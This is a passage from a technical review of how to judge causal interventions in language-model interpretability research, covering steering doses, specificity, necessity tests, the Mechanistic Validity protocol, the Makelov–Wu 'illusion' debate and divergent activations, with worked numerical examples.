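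To explain this, Xun compares headroom, the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction before the edit, with write-in, the effect at λ = 1 divided by headroom. In the 12-billion-parameter model, headroom grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. At the end of training, write-in was at most 0.11% in the three largest models, the only ones for which Xun tabulates it. Xun proposes that the model writes the variable into its activations more and more strongly, while the later computation uses it less and less.

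The 0.11% divides logits by a distance in activation space, so it is not a share of anything. Doubling the scale of the activations would change the percentage without changing the model's behaviour. The absolute effects are easier to interpret. None exceeded 0.016 logits at λ = 1, so even the one significant positive effect was tiny. An effect of 0.016 logits would move an evenly balanced choice from 50% to 50.4%.

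In the largest model, a dose of λ = 1 was about 26 times the headroom at step 1,000 but only 0.46 times the headroom at the end of training. If the two answers sat at −2.16 and +2.16 along the direction, moving from one to the other would take a dose of 4.32, so λ = 1 would cover 23% of the distance. Xun reports that the response stayed flat at every strength tested but doesn't list the strengths, so a reader can't tell whether any of them covered the whole distance.

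Even so, a modest dose probably doesn't explain the whole result. A write-in of 0.108% at a headroom of 2.16 implies an effect of about 0.002 logits. If the natural gap in the answer score were as small as 1 logit, and the model relied on this direction roughly linearly, moving 23% of the distance should have produced about 0.23 logits, a hundred times more. Larger doses might still have an effect if the response has a threshold. A direct comparison with the natural gap would help, but Xun does not report one.

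The early results are also harder to interpret because a model that can't yet do the task has no behaviour for the direction to control. At step 1,000, the largest model's answer scores separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing. The results from the end of training are more informative, particularly for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, whose scores reached an AUROC of 0.968 while steering still had no detectable effect.

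Xun calls the 43 results "null-equivalent", but a difference of less than two standard deviations means only that no effect was detected, which does not establish equivalence. In the two largest models, the typical random edit moved the score by 0.029 and 0.033 logits, more than any probe direction did. An equivalence test with a bound of, say, 0.1 logits might well succeed, though only for the doses tested.

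In AxBench, linear probes steered far worse than differences of means taken from the same data, so the finding in *Lagged Coupling* may concern probe directions more than the variable they detect. The paper is a single-author preprint. Xun fixed the analysis in advance, and both main hypotheses about when steering becomes effective had indeterminate results. A replication on two OLMo-2 models pointed the same way but counts only as weak under the study's own rules. The study is good evidence that an accurate probe need not give a useful steering direction, but much weaker evidence that the models ignore the variable.

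### Small effects from important components, large effects by force

Backups can make an important component look unimportant. In the circuit Wang and colleagues found, the Name Mover heads copy the correct name to the output and have the strongest direct effect in its favour. When the researchers knocked out all of these heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this copying took over. Under Mechanistic Validity's cut-off of 10%, the Name Movers would not belong to the main mechanism.

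Researchers call this self-repair. Ferrara notes that it can leave a locally strong intervention with a weak effect on the output. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by measuring every head's direct effect on the output again after the knockout. Another test is to remove components together. If removing A lowers the logit difference by 5%, removing B doesn't change it and removing both lowers it by 80%, the small individual effects come from redundancy. Representations of a concept can also have backups, which may be why Hao and Linzen's edit had a much smaller effect when applied only at the subject's position than when applied throughout the sentence.

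Redundancy also means that a circuit can recover a high share of an effect and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the correct name. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their own circuit. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The simpler circuit often failed this test because it lacked the model's backup heads. Their own circuit did much better when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which it differed from the model by up to 3.09 logits.

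A large effect that the researcher has forced does not prove that a vector is important to the model. Steering with a large enough multiple of almost any vector that favours "are" over "is" will flip the verb, though larger multiples cause more side effects. The probability of sufficiency is then close to 1, even though the vector may play no part in how the model handles grammatical number. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* similarly notes that a large enough circuit can reproduce a behaviour without being specific to it.

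The researcher can guard against forcing by measuring the effect of a natural-sized edit. In the running example, she would move the coordinate from −2 to +2 and measure how much of the natural 6-logit gap this recovers. Recovering 5 logits would be strong support, and recovering 0.3 would not, however large the effect becomes at higher doses. Recovering well over 100% of the gap is also a warning, because it means the edit pushes the model further toward "are" than real plural subjects do.

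### What a necessity test adds

Steering adds something to the model's activations, so it can show how the model would respond to a signal it never ordinarily receives. In a necessity test, the researcher runs the model on sentences with plural subjects, removes the information about number along the direction she is testing, and checks whether the model's preference for "are" weakens. If the model doesn't use that direction, the removal should make no difference, however well steering works.

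Pearl has a matching quantity, the probability of necessity:

PN = P(Y_{X=0} = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, when cause and effect are both present, the effect would disappear without the cause. If the cause is a plural value along the direction, a researcher can estimate PN by taking plural sentences where the model prefers "are", copying in the coordinate from a singular sentence, and measuring the fraction that switch to "is". She can estimate the probability of sufficiency (PS) by copying plural coordinates into singular sentences and measuring the fraction that switch to "are".

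A representation can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a model stores the subject's number in two places and chooses "are" if either holds "plural". Writing "plural" into one place is then enough to produce "are" in a singular sentence, but erasing it from one place in a plural sentence changes nothing. If the model instead chooses "are" only when both places hold "plural", erasing one is enough to lose "are", but writing to one doesn't produce it.

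| Natural-sized edit adds the concept | Edit removes the concept | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Large effect | The model relies on the direction, and the direction can set the verb |
| Large effect | Small effect | Backups, or a signal the model doesn't ordinarily use |
| Small effect | Large effect | The direction works only together with others, or the removal did damage |
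| Small effect | Small effect | An unused direction, a poorly chosen site, or backups |

A large effect from removing information still requires the usual controls, because damage to the model can produce the same result. The expected size of the effect depends on the method. If the natural gap between singular and plural sentences is 6 logits and the response is linear, copying a singular value into a plural sentence should lower its logit difference from +3 to −3. Ablation removes the plural information without inserting the singular value, so it should lower the difference only to 0, and the researcher should compare its effect with half the gap.

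That comparison assumes that zero is neutral. Wang and colleagues replaced components with their averages over similar sentences rather than setting them to zero, because later parts of a model may depend on the components' average value. Suppose the coordinate is +1 for singular subjects and +5 for plural ones, so the neutral value is the midpoint, +3. Setting the coordinate to 0 would make a plural subject look more singular than the average singular one, and would exaggerate the direction's importance.

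Removal would also help with *Lagged Coupling*, because it needs no choice of strength. In the largest model at the end of training, erasing the probe direction would typically change the coordinate by 2.16, more than twice the change at λ = 1. If the answers got no worse, and no backup mechanism had compensated, that would be much better evidence that the model does not use what the probe reads.

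## Applying the three criteria together

An intervention can meet any two of the three criteria and fail the third, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. The criteria also constrain each other, because steering harder usually produces a larger effect but also causes more side effects.

### Passing two and failing the third

Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" on ordinary sentences is 6 higher for plural subjects than for singular ones. A dose of 1 moves the coordinate from −2, the singular average, to +2, the plural average. The researcher tests three candidate directions. Random directions of the same length never shift the logit difference by more than 0.1.

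| Direction | Shift towards "are" at doses 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | Shift towards a plural object at dose 1 | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.02 | Sufficiency |
| Broad | 1.3, 2.6, 3.9, 5.2 | 4.9 | Specificity |
| Erratic | 2.1, −0.8, 0.6, 5.0 | 0.2 | Monotonicity |

The weak direction recovers only 7% of the natural gap, so the model probably chooses its verbs mostly by other means. Steering harder doesn't change this conclusion, because recovering half the gap would take a dose of 7.5, which puts the coordinate at +28, far outside its natural range.

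The broad direction recovers 87% of the gap, but it makes the object plural almost as strongly as the subject, so it may well represent the grammatical number of nouns in general. Neither a comparison with random directions nor a test of general knowledge would reveal this.

At dose 0.5, the erratic direction makes the subject more singular. She would have missed this if she had tested only dose 1, where the direction looks excellent. A curved representation might explain the dip, but until she shows that it does, she can't claim that adding more of the direction makes the subject more plural.

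Xu and Sun (2026) found something close to the broad direction in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one vector for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They computed each vector from the difference between activations under an instruction to apply the framework and activations under a neutral instruction. A judge model scored every answer for both frameworks on a scale from 0 to 1.

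They counted a vector as useful if it raised its own framework's score by at least 1/12, beat random vectors by at least 1/24 and did little harm to the answers. Three steering settings passed this rule on the situations used for development. Xu and Sun then measured specificity as

Spec(t) = Y_t(v_t) − Y_t(v_r)

where Y_t is the score for the target framework t, v_t is its own vector and v_r is the vector for the rival framework. If v_t really carries its framework, it should raise that framework's score more than the rival's vector does. For the three settings that had passed, the difference was close to zero.

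On eight new situations, no setting in any of the three models passed either test. By contrast, naming a framework in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered the other's. Both vectors mostly represented a general request to apply some ethical framework, and the part that distinguished them made up only 5–8% of their squared length. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, passed the specificity test at a higher dose, so the test isn't impossibly strict.

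The main experiment used only two positive doses, so it provides little evidence about monotonicity. A second judge reached the same verdicts, but its Kantian scores agreed only weakly with the first judge's. Even so, a vector can outperform random controls and leave the text intact without being specific to the concept it is named after.

### The usable range

To see how the criteria limit each other, suppose the logit difference rises by s per unit of dose and the damage, measured as the rise in cross-entropy, is kα². These are small-dose approximations. If the researcher needs an effect of at least E and will accept damage of at most D, the dose has to satisfy

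E/s ≤ α ≤ √(D/k)

With s = 0.8, k = 0.005, E = 3 logits and D = 0.1 (a rise in perplexity of about 11%), the usable range runs from 3.75 to 4.47. If the researcher's claim requires an effect of 4 logits, the lower end rises to 5, which is above the upper end, so no dose is usable. In this model, any dose above zero causes some damage, so she has to state how much she will treat as negligible, and the usable range depends on her limits as well as on the direction.

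Xu and Sun's results show the upper end of such a range. They compared the effect of the direction that separates the two frameworks with the effect of prompting. At a dose equal to the natural size of the difference between the two instructions, the direction recovered about a tenth of the separation that prompting produced, no more than a random direction of comparable size did. Larger doses raised this to between a quarter and four tenths, compared with at most an eighth for random directions. The separation grew further only at doses where the answers failed the limits on coherence and factual accuracy.

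Too large a dose can also hide an effect. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a strong edit can act as an "answer-token button", making the model give the same answer letter to every question. Suppose the target option is labelled "A" in half the questions and "B" in the other half, and the model chooses it 50% of the time without steering. A small dose might raise this to 60%, but a dose that makes the model always answer "A" would bring it back to 50%. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the direction has no effect.

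All three criteria have to hold at the same doses. Otherwise, a paper could truthfully report that the effect rises steadily from dose 0 to 5, that side effects are negligible at dose 1 and that the effect is large at dose 10, even if no single dose gives an effect that is both large and specific.

### The Mechanistic Validity protocol

No procedure for combining such tests is generally accepted. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five principles for inferring mechanisms from observations. Mechanistic Validity gives the most detailed protocol for the three criteria, and its general rule is to judge a claim by its weakest kind of evidence.

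For graded response, Mechanistic Validity asks for at least five intervention strengths and preferably seven, from below the point where the effect appears to above the point where it stops growing. The researcher plots the target effect and a measure of collateral damage on shared axes and reads off three doses:

- the threshold, the smallest dose with a reliable target effect
- the plateau, where the target effect stops growing
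- the off-target onset, where damage begins

The usable range, called the therapeutic window in the protocol, runs from the threshold dose to the dose at which off-target effects begin. The researcher computes the selectivity ratio (here called the selectivity index) at the threshold dose, using at least one related task, and repeats the calculation for random components of the same size. She reports effect magnitude both as an absolute value and as the share recovered.

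Ablation has no multiplier, but the protocol can still give it a dose. The researcher replaces the activation with

α · ablated + (1 − α) · original

and raises α from 0 to 1. The same formula works for an interchange intervention, with the value from the source run in place of the ablated one. These doses have a natural maximum, which steering lacks.

The protocol also covers whether the edit reached its target, whether the effect survives new prompts and whether it appears in other models. Researchers have to name any step they skipped. Mechanistic Validity sorts the results into tiers of support, citing Bradford Hill and GRADE for the idea. Of the protocol's six criteria, only effect magnitude is needed to move a claim up to "mechanistically supported", while graded response and selectivity matter at the next tier. The broad direction could therefore reach "mechanistically supported" unless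 it failed a test from another part of the framework. That seems too lenient, because a large effect without specificity may belong to a different concept.

### The agreement example

Mechanistic Validity illustrates the protocol with invented numbers. A researcher uses DAS to learn a direction said to encode subject-verb agreement, then adds multiples of it at every token. She measures accuracy on agreement sentences and perplexity on general text. The last two columns below show two versions of the selectivity index. The raw index divides the accuracy gain in percentage points by the rise in perplexity, and the relative index divides the percentage increase in accuracy by the percentage increase in perplexity.

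| Dose | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Gain in accuracy | Rise in perplexity | Raw index | Relative index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1 | 18.4 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 63.0 | 18.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 18.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 19.1 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 71.8 | 21.3 | 9.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 71.9 | 26.7 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 68.1 | 41.2 | 6.0 | 22.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

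Mechanistic Validity puts the threshold at about 1 and both the plateau and the onset of off-target effects at about 5, so the usable window runs from about 1 to 5. It concludes that the direction has a modest, specific effect, with no margin between the plateau and the onset of off-target effects.

Monotonicity holds from dose 0 to dose 10. Accuracy falls by 3.8 points at dose 20, but perplexity has more than doubled at that dose, so the fall is weak evidence against the direction. The same fall would be stronger evidence at a dose that barely raised perplexity. The example doesn't compare the doses with ordinary activations, so even dose 1 could push activations outside their natural range.

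The threshold depends partly on sample size, because a larger sample can make a smaller effect reliable. If the accuracies at two doses came from independent samples of 1,000 sentences each, a gain of 3.3 points would be about 1.5 standard errors, and dose 1 would fall below the threshold. With 100,000 sentences each, the gain of 0.9 points at dose 0.5 would be more than four standard errors, and the threshold would drop to 0.5. Testing the same sentences at each dose usually makes the comparison more precise, but the threshold still depends on sample size. It would be better to start the usable range at the dose that produces the smallest effect the researcher cares about.

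The evidence for specificity is weaker than the verdict suggests. Perplexity on general text can reveal general damage, but the protocol also requires a related task and random directions, and the example includes neither. The direction might change the number of every noun, as the broad direction does, and the table would not show it.

The researcher also needs a rule for the upper end of the window. Perplexity is up 4% at dose 2 and 16% at dose 5. If she accepts a rise of up to 20%, she can use dose 5, for a gain of 9.7 points. If she accepts only 5%, the highest tested dose she can use is 2, and the gain is 7.1 points.

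On sufficiency, the unsteered model is 37.9 points short of perfect accuracy, and the best gain in the table, 9.8 points, closes about a quarter of that gap. The gain at dose 2 closes 19% of it. These results could support a claim that the direction contributes to agreement, but not that it is the main thing the model uses. Perfect accuracy is also a more debatable yardstick than the natural gap between singular and plural sentences.

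Overall accuracy is an odd way to measure the effect of adding a fixed direction. If the direction represents "plural", adding it to every sentence should raise accuracy on plural subjects and lower it on singular ones. Overall accuracy could still rise if most of the test subjects were plural. If 72% were plural, a model that always chose the plural verb would score 72%, almost exactly the plateau in the table. Separate accuracies for singular and plural subjects would show whether this happened.

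### Pass marks

Mechanistic Validity gives different pass marks on different pages. The table compares those in its protocol with those in its *External Validity* (2026) and its pages on the individual criteria.

| | Protocol | *External Validity* | Separate criterion pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | At least 5, preferably 7 | At least 5 | At least 7 |
| Selectivity | Under 10 is "not selective" | Above 3 | At least 2 |
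| Size | Recovery above 0.8 of a large full-model effect supports a strong claim | Recovery of at least 0.70 | At least 0.10 for each component |

Some of the differences in size are reasonable, since a whole circuit should recover more than a single component. The selectivity thresholds are harder to reconcile. In the agreement example at dose 2, the raw index of 10.1 passes all three. The relative index of 3.0 fails the protocol's threshold, barely passes the one in *External Validity* and easily passes the third. At dose 5, the raw index passes two thresholds and the relative index fails all three.

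The raw index also depends on arbitrary units. Writing accuracy as a fraction instead of a percentage would reduce it from 10.1 to 0.10. Replacing perplexity with its logarithm would raise it to about 190, which the protocol would class as acceptable even for a drug. At dose 1, where the protocol says to measure selectivity, perplexity rises from 18.4 to 18.7, and rounding alone allows an index anywhere between about 8 and 17.

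In drug development, a selectivity index is normally a unitless ratio of two concentrations, such as the concentration that harms half the cells divided by the concentration that gives half the wanted effect. The nearest equivalent here is the dose where damage begins divided by the dose where the effect begins, which is 5/1, or 5. This direction would not be selective on the protocol's scale, although there is no special reason to apply pharmacological cut-offs to language models. Mechanistic Validity calls them "conventions, not laws".

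For monotonicity, *External Validity* requires a curve that never falls and an R² above 0.8. The R² requirement doesn't test whether the curve falls, and it isn't clear which function the researcher should fit. A Hill equation with a maximum gain of 8.6 points, a half-maximal dose of 1.2 and an exponent of 3 fits all seven accuracies with an R² of about 0.90, which meets the requirement even though accuracy falls at dose 20. A straight line fitted to doses 0 to 10, where accuracy never falls, has an R² of only 0.70, which doesn't meet it.

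Whether an intervention meets the requirement that the effect never falls depends on how far the researcher raises the dose. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Choose an Instrument* recommends multipliers from 0 to 20, which include the one dose at which the example fails.

*External Validity* also requires an effect at least one standard deviation above the average of random ablations of the same size. If the random effects are normally distributed, about one random ablation in six would meet this threshold. Applied work sometimes uses an even weaker standard. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) treats a set of features as sufficient if activating it improves the model's reasoning, without requiring a minimum improvement, though it describes this as only partial sufficiency.

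Fixed thresholds stop researchers from adjusting their standards to fit their results. But researchers also need to state each threshold's units, the dose and the comparison task. Otherwise, two researchers with the same data can truthfully report opposite conclusions.

### Scores that merge the criteria

Some evaluations combine several of these measurements into one number, as AxBench does with a harmonic mean. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measures two quantities separately. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that show the intended concept, and the coherence score covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt.

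They tested ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, on four models with 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an edit as successful if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the 30 tokens the model generated. To compare methods with different multipliers, they measured the dose as the length of the change to the activation divided by the activation's original length.

Success rose with the size of the edit and then levelled off, while the text eventually became repetitive. In one Gemma-2-2B example, an edit 0.6 times the length of the activation produced a sensible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica, which scored 7 for coherence. With a different prompt and an edit of 0.7, the model named a song "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" and kept repeating the word, and the output scored 3. Both outputs count as successes. The two best methods edited activations through the model's output vocabulary.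 They succeeded 50–60% of the time while keeping coherence within a point of the unedited model's average, but prompting did better.

Plotting coherence against success shows how much coherence the text loses at a given success rate, which is the trade-off a user cares about. The plot doesn't show the dose, so a reader can't see where the effect starts or whether it reverses. Coherence also measures only one kind of off-target effect. If steering towards coffee also brought in tea and cake, the text could still be perfectly coherent. And because success means that a word appears, a direction that only raises the score of "yoga" does as well on this measure as one that represents yoga.

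Better statistics don't remove these limits. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives statistical guarantees for the average of a bounded score over sampled inputs and interventions. These guarantees can show that one method's claimed advantage over another is unsupported, but the average can be high even if the effect reverses on some inputs or at some intervention strengths.

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* describes the Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline, which prescribes an order for gathering evidence. The researcher first derives a prediction from the supposed mechanism and registers it before generating the test data. She then intervenes, with controls and a dose-response analysis, and reports the effect size. Finally, she tests the claim under new conditions without changing any settings.

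Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network. The prediction separated 300 new networks with an AUROC of 0.97, and weight edits aimed at the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 cases. Of the 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds, which is reassuring because it shows that the thresholds could rule hypotheses out.

The pipeline suits claims about a whole population of networks. Researchers can train hundreds of small networks but not hundreds of large language models, so with the large models they would usually have to settle for testing a single model on new sentences. The pipeline complements the three criteria. Registering a prediction prevents a researcher from choosing her hypothesis after seeing the data, but she still has to decide which off-target effects to look for.

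### A test with known features

Researchers don't know beforehand which concepts a language model has or where it represents them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) avoided this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by defining the features themselves and training small networks to output them. One network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were statistically independent, and the network learned both perfectly.

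For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues steered the network with the difference between its predicted internal patterns when the feature was present and when it was absent. Moving along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy answer on every test item without changing any hard answer. Moving along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answers and changed the easy ones only when the edit was extremely large. They concluded that the representations were causally sufficient and specific.

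This is a rare case where researchers could check both properties against features they knew the network computed. Even here, specificity depended on the size of the edit. Each feature fully determined one output, but the hard feature needed much smaller edits than the easy one because the network represented it less strongly. The size of the edit needed to flip an answer is therefore a poor guide to how much a feature matters, and researchers should scale edits to each feature's natural range.

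The check was also much easier than usual. Independent training features remove the problem of correlated concepts, and a network with two outputs has few places for side effects to appear. Yes-or-no labels could also have hidden smaller changes.

### What to report

A researcher who picks the best of several doses and reports the result on the same sentences will overstate the effect. If a direction does nothing and the readouts at seven doses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of them will show a gain of about 1.35 points on average. Choosing the dose on one set of sentences and measuring the effect on another avoids this bias. *MoRFI* (2026) used this split for steering with sparse-autoencoder features, and the average gain was 23.0% on the data used to fit the strengths and 21.2% on the held-out test data. However, the chosen strengths pushed activations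 well past the levels that the steering was meant to restore, so a dose that works on held-out data may still be unnatural.

A report on an intervention should include:

1. The claim, the readout, and the changes that the target concept implies and rules out, all written down before the test.
2. The data used to choose the direction, its sign, the layer and the dose, and the separate data used for the results.
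3. At least seven doses, including zero and negative ones, with the natural range marked.
4. Target and off-target effects at every dose on shared axes, with broken outputs included and at least one closely related comparison task.
5. The effects of control directions at the same doses.
6. The smallest effect that would support the claim, the largest acceptable damage, and the usable range that results, even if it is empty.
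7. The size of the effect within that range, in absolute terms and as a share of the natural gap, and the share of inputs on which it reverses.
8. Any of these tests that the researcher did not run.

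## What an intervention can pass and still be unfaithful

Intervening on a direction can produce a smooth dose-response curve, leave related tasks unaffected, outperform the controls and recover the whole natural gap, even when the model does not use that direction. Small artificial networks are the clearest examples, because a reader can check every number in them.

### A direction that borrows its effect

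Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The unit h₃ copies x to the output. The unit h₁ also holds x, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it changed.

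The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the coordinate along v is 1/√2 in the base run and 5/√2 in the source run, so an interchange intervention adds (4/√2)v, which is (2, 2, 0).

| What the researcher copies from the source run | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
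| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The coordinate along v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but copying the coordinate along v works as well as copying h₃. The disconnected unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the edit transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit, which can affect the output.

This direction does very well on the tests. Moving a fraction α of the way gives an output of 1 + 4α, so the response is monotone. The full edit recovers the whole natural gap, and the coordinate along v takes a value that an ordinary input produces. The direction also passes a necessity test, even though it is unfaithful. Erasing the coordinate along v for an input of 1 leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. Only specificity goes untested, because the network has no other output in which a side effect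 could appear.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each of the model's layers contains an MLP, which expands a vector to 3,072 dimensions and then projects it back to 768. The projection discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so there are many disconnected directions. They used DAS to find a direction for whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, searching both the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream after that layer.

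| What they copied from the source run | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, without the part that the Name Mover heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

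Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the output should not change the direction's effect, but doing so reduced the effect by more than two thirds. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer, which is hard to explain if the MLP ordinarily carries the signal. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, so DAS can find a good direction when it searches there. The researchers also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging a signal.

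### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They apply the same check to h₃, the unit that really does the copying. The output weights map one component of the h₃ direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), to zero, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). An interchange using only this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check wrongly rejects h₃.

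However, this result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Interchange along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would increase the discrepancy, but it reduces it. After rescaling, v also passes the check, so the check still doesn't distinguish the two directions. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6, and the check rejects both. The network is too small to settle the matter. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between its directions artificial, since rotating the hidden units would make v the ordinary route and h₃ the odd one.

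The more serious disagreement is about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of predictions a failure to find anything, and cite rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. They also warn that a large percentage fall in logit difference can be tiny in absolute terms. But the average difference here started at about 3.5, so the 46.7% fall is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share this signal, and that three with effects this large would together flip the answer.

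Wu and colleagues' criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. That experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the directions may have no meaning beyond those pairs. The direction for name order doesn't have this problem, because the researchers tested it on new names and sentences.

The two checks are fairly good evidence that the MLP direction isn't GPT-2's ordinary route. The MLP could still contain two real signals that cancel out until the edit separates them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because the same cancellation would have to occur in very many layers. A researcher who finds a direction inside a component should therefore also replace the whole component and repeat the edit without the disconnected part. Searching the residual stream is safer, because everything earlier layers contribute at that position passes through it.

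### States the model never reaches by itself

In the copying network, h₁ always equals h₃ and h₂ is always 0, so no input can produce the state (3, 2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states divergent and examines when they matter.

Divergence from natural activations is hard to avoid. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Repeatedly copying single coordinates between activations will eventually produce a point outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in real models and found that three common methods moved activations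 away from their natural distribution: adding a difference of means, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS.

Some divergence is harmless. If later layers ignore a change, it doesn't affect the output. If they use only the sign of a coordinate, it doesn't matter that an edit pairs a value of 0.5 with other values that never normally occur with it. But Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out before the output is harmless to a claim about behaviour, but it could invalidate a claim about what an intermediate layer computes.

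Their harmful example has three units that output zero whenever their input is negative:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero. Classes A and B have two inputs each. The researcher steers the B inputs with the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), at a dose of 1.

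| Input | Activations | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B1, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both steered inputs now count as A. Their average score, 0.375, equals the average for real A inputs, and neither score falls as the dose rises from 0 to 1. B2 becomes an A by a normal route, but B1 does so through u₃, a unit that no unedited input activates.

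Interchange along the same direction would have exposed the problem, because it moves B1 only two thirds as far and the score stays at 0. In the copying network, however, interchange was the edit that gave the misleading result.

A hidden route can also cause side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. The network classifies the steered B1 as A while that number is below 0.75 and as C above it, though it would never classify an unedited input as C while the number is below 1. A specificity test that used only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend varying the context and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

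### Training edits to land on natural activations

Grant and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose an edit should produce a plural subject while leaving the object singular. The researcher collects ordinary sentences with that combination, averages their activations, and penalises the edit for landing far from the average. The total training objective is

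L = L_DAS + ε·L_CL

where L_DAS measures whether the edit changes behaviour as intended, L_CL measures the distance from the natural average, and ε sets the weight of the penalty.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy, the share of interchange interventions that give the predicted answer. On artificial data with ten classes, training on a modified version of the penalty alone cut measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy of about 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. Directions that caused less divergence also transferred better to classes outside the training data, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer. This suggests that divergence is worth reporting even when an edit seems to work.

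Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden route but doesn't eliminate it. They also say they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

An average of natural activations need not be natural. In their example, the average of A1 and A2 is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so an edit that hit this target perfectly would not produce an A. This also weakens one of their checks, which moves the steered activation to the nearest point between the natural A activations and tests whether the effect survives. The steered B1 and B2 both move to the same midpoint and lose their effects, although B2 used a normal route. The loss of B1's effect is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that divergence caused it. Their other suggestion, to look for units that become active only under the edit, would distinguish the two cases.

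### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

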